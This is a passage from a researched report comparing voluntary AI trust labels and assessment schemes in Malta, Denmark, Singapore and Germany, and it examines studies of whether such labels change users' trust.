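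MDIA has also become Malta's lead market surveillance authority under the EU's AI Act. According to MDIA's *Artificial Intelligence* page, it has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Because MDIA both issues voluntary marks and enforces binding law, the two are easy to confuse. A TARF applicant must state whether its system is high-risk under the Act, but a mark of credit does not replace the conformity assessment that the Act requires for such systems.

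### Denmark's seal for companies

The D-seal (*D-mærket* in Danish) is awarded to companies rather than to products or services. It covers IT security and responsible data use, with AI as one part. Invest in Denmark's announcement, *Denmark is launching new labelling program for IT*, presented the seal as a key part of Denmark's AI strategy.

The Danish Business Authority, a government agency, started a prototype, and the Danish Industry Foundation funded the scheme. Information Age's *Denmark launches seal of approval for tech* report puts the scheme's cost at 18 million kroner. An independent private organisation runs the seal. The foundation's partners are the Confederation of Danish Industry, the Danish Chamber of Commerce, the small-business association SMVdanmark and the Danish Consumer Council. Unlike the consortium that wrote VDE SPEC 90012, the seal's backers therefore include a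 consumer representative.

Erhvervsministeriet's prototype report, *Afrapportering fra sprintforløb til udvikling af prototype for ny datamærkningsordning*, describes a dilemma between making the seal easy enough to attract many companies and strict enough to set them apart. The people consulted broadly supported starting with lenient criteria and tightening them later.

#### What a company must show

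Jensen (2021), in *Danmarks nye mærkningsordning for it-sikkerhed og ansvarlig dataanvendelse*, sets out the criteria as they stood shortly after the launch. Jensen directed the programme. There are eight:

1. Management and governance
2. Staff awareness and safe behaviour
3. Technical IT security
4. Requirements for suppliers
5. Transparency and control of data
6. Privacy and security by design and by default
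7. Reliable algorithms and AI
8. Data ethics

Each criterion breaks down into narrower ones and finally into concrete requirements. For example, technical IT security includes protection against malware, which includes protection against unwanted email, which has three requirements. VDE's label similarly turns a value into observables. The two schemes are also directly linked, since Jensen names the AI Ethics Impact Group, whose report led to VDE's label, among the sources for the AI criterion.

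That criterion has three parts: human oversight and transparency, the quality of data and models, and putting these requirements into practice during development. The separate criterion on data ethics also matters for AI. According to DataEthics.eu's *Danish labeling program for digital accountability*, a company must put people at the centre and assess short- and long-term risks before it uses data.

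Not every company has to meet all eight. According to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the requirements depend on the company's size, business model, use of data and IT, and effect on people. For the lowest-risk group, Jensen lists a minimum of 17 detailed criteria, such as backups, software updates and information about cookies. The requirements for suppliers, privacy by design, AI and data ethics apply only if they are relevant to the company's activities. The only item about AI in the minimum list is an inventory of IT systems, which must include the uses of algorithms and AI.

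This makes sense for a hairdresser with a booking system, who would gain little from writing rules for machine learning. It also means two companies can display the same seal after meeting very different requirements. A buyer of AI software would need to know whether the seventh criterion applied to the supplier.

#### How the organisation checks compliance

A company answers questions that place it in a risk group, then evaluates itself against the requirements for that group. This part is free. If it wants the seal, it applies and pays for a check by the D-seal organisation, which awards the seal if the result is satisfactory. In 2021 the check cost 2,800 kroner for a company with up to nine employees and 52,250 kroner for one with 250 to 999. Jensen's presentation gives no period of validity for the seal or details of how closely the organisation examines each answer.

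DataEthics.eu's *Danish Companies Behind Seal For Digital Responsibility* criticised the planned scheme for having no independent auditing or governance. The outside check makes the finished scheme more than a self-declaration, though the price of 2,800 kroner is unlikely to cover a long audit.

UNIwise, a D-seal holder that supplies a digital examination platform, could reuse much of the documentation it had prepared for ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. It also wrote a formal data ethics policy for the seal, according to an OECD case description. UNIwise expected the AI requirements to make it more competitive because it was developing a product that used AI.

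The seal is some evidence about a company's products, because the AI criterion covers model quality and the development process, but it does not guarantee the quality of each one. Biometric Update's *Trust Stamp wins D-seal denoting responsible biometric data use* reports an award to a firm that sells AI face recognition tools to banks, governments and aid organisations. Such a firm may handle every photograph lawfully and still have one product that confuses faces more often than another. Both products would have the same seal, as would any product the firm released the following month.

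### Singapore's testing toolkit

AI Verify consists of a checklist and software for testing models. Singapore's media and telecommunications regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched it as a pilot in May 2022 with the country's data protection commission. In June 2023 IMDA released the software as open source and set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop it with companies.

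The framework has eleven principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and benefit to society and the environment. For each one, the company answers questions about its processes and identifies the documents that support its answers. This half of AI Verify resembles the many indicators in VDE's label that concern documentation.

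The other half tests the model itself on three of the principles:

- **Fairness.** The software compares results between groups of people, for example how often the model wrongly rejects members of each group. The company chooses which measures of fairness to use.
- **Robustness.** The software alters the inputs and measures how far performance drops. For images it can add noise, blur or simulated fog.
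- **Explainability.** The software estimates how much each input feature contributed to the model's results.

These tests work on models that use tables or images to sort cases into categories or predict a number. The company supplies the model and a set of test data with the right answers, and it can run everything on its own computers without handing either to the government. The software then produces a report that combines the test results with the answers to the checklist.

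The AI Verify report is not a certificate. It has no pass mark or expiry date, and its test results apply only to the model and data that the company used. IMDA states that AI Verify does not set ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system is safe or free from risks and biases. A company may say it has tested its model with AI Verify and show the results, but it cannot claim that Singapore's government has approved the model.

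A company that tests its own model also chooses the test data. TÜV AUSTRIA's example of the painted metal parts showed how much this choice can change an accuracy figure. The results would be much more convincing if an outside tester ran the same software on fresh samples.

In 2024 the AI Verify Foundation released a separate tool for generative AI, Project Moonshot, which tests large language models and applications built on them. It can run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a method for scoring the answers. It also supports red-teaming, in which testers or automated tools try to provoke harmful or forbidden answers.

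In 2025 IMDA added a draft starter kit for testing applications that use language models. It focuses on four risks: made-up information, undesirable content, disclosure of confidential data, and vulnerability to manipulative prompts. The kit is more useful to chatbot developers than the original toolkit, but an application that scores well on a benchmark may still fail on other prompts that users write.

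### A careful company with a poor image classifier

Suppose a company sells software that checks whether photographs uploaded for an identity card are usable. The company encrypts the photographs, deletes them on time, trains its staff and documents its data, but the software rejects 30% of usable photographs.

The D-seal would show buyers that the company has good practices, but probably not that its classifier rejects 30%. If the AI criterion applied, checking the company's procedures for model quality might uncover the problem. Buyers would still see the same seal on a competitor whose classifier rejects 2%.

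In Malta the result would depend on the scheme and level. Under the 2019 scheme, the company should have declared its accuracy in the Blueprint, and an auditor might have exposed a false figure. A level 1 mark with the same four objectives as the ministry's would confirm sound handling of data and changes, which are this company's strengths. At level 2, the company could ask to be assessed only on confidentiality and privacy. MDIA might insist on a wider scope, but none of the five groups of controls sets a minimum accuracy.

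AI Verify is the most likely of the three to expose the fault, provided that someone checks the classifier's accuracy before blur is added. A test might use 1,000 usable photographs, 600 of people under 60 and 400 of older people. If the classifier rejects 180 from the younger group and 120 from the older one, both groups have an error rate of 30%, so the gap is zero and the model looks fair by this measure. If slight blur lowers the share of correct decisions from 70% to 68%, the model also looks fairly robust. The poor performance shows up in the 70% that the robustness test starts from. Even that figure could look good if the company tested only on well-lit studio portraits, and the report would then not show the fault at all.

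VDE's letter grades would add a description of this product, with privacy and reliability graded separately. If the product earned an A for privacy, the buyer could still see whether it scored worse on, for example, explaining a rejection to the person affected. The reliability grade would help less because it sets no maximum error rate, so a classifier that rejects three in ten usable photographs could still get a good grade.

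## Who uses the schemes and what a label tells a buyer

A label helps buyers only if products carry it. For most of these schemes, the only public evidence of use is a few named companies or projects. Even complete figures would be hard to compare because they would cover different things. TÜV SÜD certifies AI applications, the D-seal goes to whole companies, and Singapore has run a pilot with a fixed group of participants. Anyone can download VDE's specification or the IAIS catalogue, but the number of downloads would not show how many assessments followed.

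### What VDE offers in 2026

VDE's *When Does Artificial Intelligence Earn Trust?* page describes the association's current offer. It does not name any product that carries the A to G label or any register where a buyer could look one up. It also does not mention the public database that Hallensleben described in 2023.

Companies may still be using the specification privately. Hauschke and Hildebrandt intended it for many contexts, and a purchasing department could use it to grade competing products without publishing the ratings. The lack of labelled products therefore shows only that the label has not become visible on the market.

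VDE earns money from services related to the standards. It offers companies a free half-hour conversation before they pay for help with the MISSION KI standard. Its consultants also help companies determine a system's risk class under the AI Act and the resulting requirements. The AIQ audit is the service that leads to an independent seal.

Buyers may know VDE better from the safety marks on electrical products, but its AI label does not offer the same assurance. The safety marks follow much stricter rules, under which VDE's testing institute requires full compliance with the testing requirements and inspects the factory periodically.

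### The joint specification with IEEE

In November 2024 the IEEE Standards Association, the standards body of a worldwide engineering organisation, announced a joint specification for assessing the trustworthiness of AI. It worked on the specification with VDE, the Positive AI initiative and the French research institute IRT SystemX. The partners combined VDE's specification with Positive AI's framework and IEEE's certification programme, CertifAIEd. They kept VDE's grades rather than using a pass or fail result.

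The joint specification has six principles, while VDE's label has five values. The specification no longer has a separate heading for accountability, and it makes human oversight, which VDE treats as a criterion under accountability, part of a separate principle. Social and environmental well-being also has its own grade, much as the AI Ethics Impact Group proposed for sustainability in 2020.

The partners wanted to build a certification programme, the AI Trust label, on the joint specification, and they invited companies and policymakers to help develop the programme. They also gave the text to an IEEE working group, P8000, to turn into a standard. The clearest result so far is that MISSION KI used the specification in developing its own, according to the IEEE Standards Association. VDE's 2026 overview still presents version 1.0 of VDE's own specification and does not mention the joint one.

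IEEE also reported that 167 people in 28 countries had qualified as assessors under CertifAIEd, its older programme. This figure does not show how many products they have assessed, and none of them needed to use the joint specification.

### Named users of the other schemes

VDE was still advertising assessments under the MISSION KI standard in February 2026, after the project that produced it had ended. VDE's service page lists no customers. It describes VDE as a participant in the standard's development, which leaves it unclear who maintains the text now. The OECD's *MISSION KI* policy entry lists the initiative as active, but an OECD analyst last updated it on 25 December 2025, in the project's final days. The standard covers attacks on AI systems, and attackers' methods change, so buyers will learn less from a pass each year if nobody revises the criteria.

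TÜV SÜD has at least one named certificate holder, Digicust, which automates customs clearance for industrial and logistics companies. An announcement on PresseBox describes Digicust's assessment as the first AI assessment under ethical criteria and says it took about a year, ending in summer 2024. A supplier that releases a new model every few months would struggle with such a long process. TÜV SÜD's test mark for low-risk AI, introduced in July 2025, is a separate scheme.

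UNIwise and Trust Stamp are documented holders of the D-seal, but two names do not show how many companies hold it or whether the number is growing. Similarly, the mark of credit for Malta's utilities project does not show how many other projects have one or whether that number is growing. Malta's voluntary rules are also changing. *Malta* (Micallef Grimaud, Scicluna and Grima, 2026) reports that the country is updating its ethical framework, certification programme and sandbox to fit the AI Act.

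### Singapore's assurance pilot

Singapore tried out independent testing in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched in February 2025. They paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair tested a real application in its actual setting, whereas most public benchmarks test the underlying model. The organisers wanted to find out how such testing should work, so taking part was not a certification.

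The organisers drew four main lessons:

- **Choose the risks first.** The application's purpose determines which failures matter, so the testers need to spend time on this before they design any tests.
- **Expect to create test data.** Participants rarely had a suitable data set to hand. People and AI tools had to produce realistic, unusual and hostile inputs.
- **Test the steps in between.** An application may search for documents, select passages and then write an answer. If the testers look only at the answer, they may not learn which step went wrong.
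- **Check the automated judges.** Human reviewers cannot mark thousands of answers, so testers use language models to do it. People then have to compare a sample of the model's marks with their own.

These lessons help explain why few schemes give buyers a simple error rate for generative AI. Two competent testers could create different data, calibrate their judges differently and get different figures for the same chatbot. But an outside tester avoids the weakness of self-testing with AI Verify's original toolkit.

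### Legal weight under the AI Act

No voluntary label replaces the conformity assessment that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. In this assessment, the provider shows that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity before putting it on the market. These requirements start to apply in December 2027. The first of the Act's bans took effect on 2 February 2025.

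For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Some biometric systems and regulated products need assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved for this work. A voluntary certificate from an outside auditor may therefore involve more independent checking than the compulsory procedure, but it has less legal effect.

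VDE SPEC 90012 is not a harmonised standard, so even a provider with five As on the label has to demonstrate compliance in some other way. The provider can reuse the documents that support its grades, which may save a good deal of work.

Providers of low-risk systems have some duties too. Micallef Grimaud and colleagues explain that a provider must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot, unless this is obvious. A chatbot could get an A for transparency for its excellent documentation and still break this rule.

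VDE lists lower liability risk among the benefits of an assessment under the MISSION KI standard. This is plausible because good records help a manufacturer defend itself, but they don't remove its liability. A new EU directive, which member states must adopt into national law by 9 December 2026, extends strict product liability to software and AI, which means a manufacturer can be liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not negligent. The directive also lets courts order the disclosure of evidence, so a poor rating in the assessment file could help the claimant.

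EU consumer law on unfair commercial practices forbids traders to display a trust mark without the necessary authorisation. This rule protects marks with a clear owner, such as the D-seal, better than the letters in VDE's specification, which does not say who may award them.

### Do people understand the labels?

Supporters of AI labels assume that they help people make better decisions. When presenting the MISSION KI standard, VDE (2025) argued that attention to transparency and trustworthiness increases user acceptance. In two studies, researchers asked people about AI labels, but neither study tested VDE's.

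For *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI. They showed the interviewees prototype labels for two image recognition models. The labels resembled EU energy labels and covered energy use, accuracy, speed and robustness. The interviewees also compared the labels with longer formats, including a research paper, a blog article and an IBM fact sheet.

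The interviewees liked how quickly they could read the labels. They made over 50 remarks about how labels could help with decisions, and another 20 about explaining AI to customers or colleagues. But they misunderstood some of the contents. One person thought the robustness rating meant that the model rarely hallucinated, when it measured resistance to manipulated images. Several could not tell how the overall score combined the individual results. Buyers would have the same question about VDE's averaged letters.

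The choice of properties on a label also influenced what people considered important. When talking about AI in general, the interviewees focused on the quality of the predictions. When shown the labels, they mentioned energy use and accuracy 20 times each. VDE's label includes ecological impact in its fairness grade, so it is unlikely to draw as much attention to energy use.

Fischer and colleagues conclude that their study validates labels as a valuable tool, but 16 interviews can't establish that. They recruited participants through a public call that mentioned labelling, so people who doubted the idea were less likely to apply. Five interviewees had worked with one of the researchers before. The researchers also counted remarks, not people, so one talkative person could contribute several. Most importantly, no interviewee had to choose a model and then find out whether the label had led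 to a better choice.

For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 ordinary users and surveyed 302 Swiss residents, a sample representative of the population by age and gender. The study used the Swiss Digital Trust Label, for which outside auditors check a digital service against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

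Each survey participant chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust each system and how willing they would be to use it. They then learned about the label and rated the same two systems again, this time assuming each had received it.

| Average rating | Without the label | With the label |
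|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

All four increases were statistically significant. However, every participant saw the version without the label first, and no comparison group rated the systems twice without a label. Some participants may have raised their second rating because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The label's owner, the Swiss Digital Initiative, contributed 2,500 francs towards the survey sample, though Scharowski and colleagues state that independent researchers did all the work.

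Of the 12 interviewees, 11 roughly understood what the label's security criteria covered, but only two understood the term "fair user interaction". Buyers could easily misread VDE's fairness grade too, since few would guess that it covers working conditions and electronic waste.

#### More trust in the same system

*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three later experiments, with 128, 232 and 846 people, that avoided the weakness in the Swiss survey by showing the label to only some participants. In the largest, with participants recruited to represent the UK population, average trust in a system's competence was 5.06 out of 7 with a label and 4.27 without one. Average intention to use the system was 4.04 with the label and 3.40 without. The effect was about the same for high and low stakes, unlike in the Swiss survey.

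The second experiment compared a plain label with one that listed the seven requirements in the EU's ethics guidelines for AI. Both labels were for the same fictional software for judging job applications, but people trusted it more when they saw the longer one. The added text described what a trustworthy system should be like, but included no test results or other information about how well this software met each requirement.

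*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), however, found that seals generally made no difference to trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews one possible explanation, that labels add little above a certain level of trustworthiness because people already trust the system. This would fit the smaller gains for low-stakes uses in the Swiss survey, but not the similar effects that de Almeida and colleagues found at both levels of stakes.

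### Trust without quality

Higher trust is useful to a buyer only if labelled products are better. Suppose 50 of 100 products are reliable. If a scheme labels 40 of the reliable products and 10 of the unreliable ones, a labelled product has an 80% chance of being reliable, and an unlabelled one only 20%. If the scheme instead rewards good paperwork and labels 25 of each, the chance is 50% with or without the label. People might still trust the labelled products more, but they would have no good reason to.

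The surveys and experiments cannot show which case is closer to the truth. Scharowski et al. and de Almeida et al. described hypothetical systems, so the ratings could not be compared with actual quality. To find out, someone would have to follow labelled and unlabelled products in use and count their errors. A public register would make this much easier, particularly if it also recorded refusals and withdrawals. A buyer who knows only the successful applicants can't tell how selective a scheme is.

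Some of the Swiss interviewees raised the same objection, fearing that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Only 55% of those surveyed thought the label addressed their concerns about AI. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend including performance indicators in the label or publishing them alongside it. For VDE's label, this could mean printing an error rate next to the reliability grade, with a description of the test sample. This would be harder to read than a single letter, but buyers could see how often the system made errors in testing.

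A certification label is either present or absent, so a buyer can't distinguish a product that failed from one that nobody has assessed. VDE's grades could show that a product did poorly, but few providers would choose to publish an E, and if they leave the label off, the buyer is no better informed. The EU energy label avoids this problem because sellers have to display it.

Widespread labelling might put pressure on providers whose products have no label. In the largest experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, some participants saw a labelled system before an unlabelled one. Their average intention to use the unlabelled system was 3.03 out of 7, compared with 3.32 among people who had seen no label. If buyers react like this, providers of good products have a reason to get them assessed, but a small company that has a good product and can't afford an audit would also be at a disadvantage.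 Participants were told that the second system had no label, which buyers in a shop might not notice.

Many people would trust an independent issuer. In the Swiss survey, 49% wanted the government to award the label, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. Interviewees in the study by Fischer and colleagues also tended to favour an independent authority, but nearly half worried that such a body could be biased or manipulated. Independence makes it less likely that a provider can buy a favourable result, but it doesn't help much if the issuer examines only documents.

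Users may correct their first impressions through experience. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* page summarises an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. At first they trusted certified systems more and were less vigilant with them. After using the system, they relied mainly on how well it had worked, and an unreliable system disappointed them more if it had a certificate. However, the certificate helped people follow correct advice from unreliable systems more often.

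This is reassuring for products whose mistakes users can see. A warehouse manager will notice if a robot keeps taking the wrong route. But a company that screens job applications with software will rarely discover that it rejected the best candidate, and the candidate may never learn that software was involved. Buyers of such products learn slowly, if at all, that their trust was misplaced, so the assessment behind the label has to be reliable from the start.
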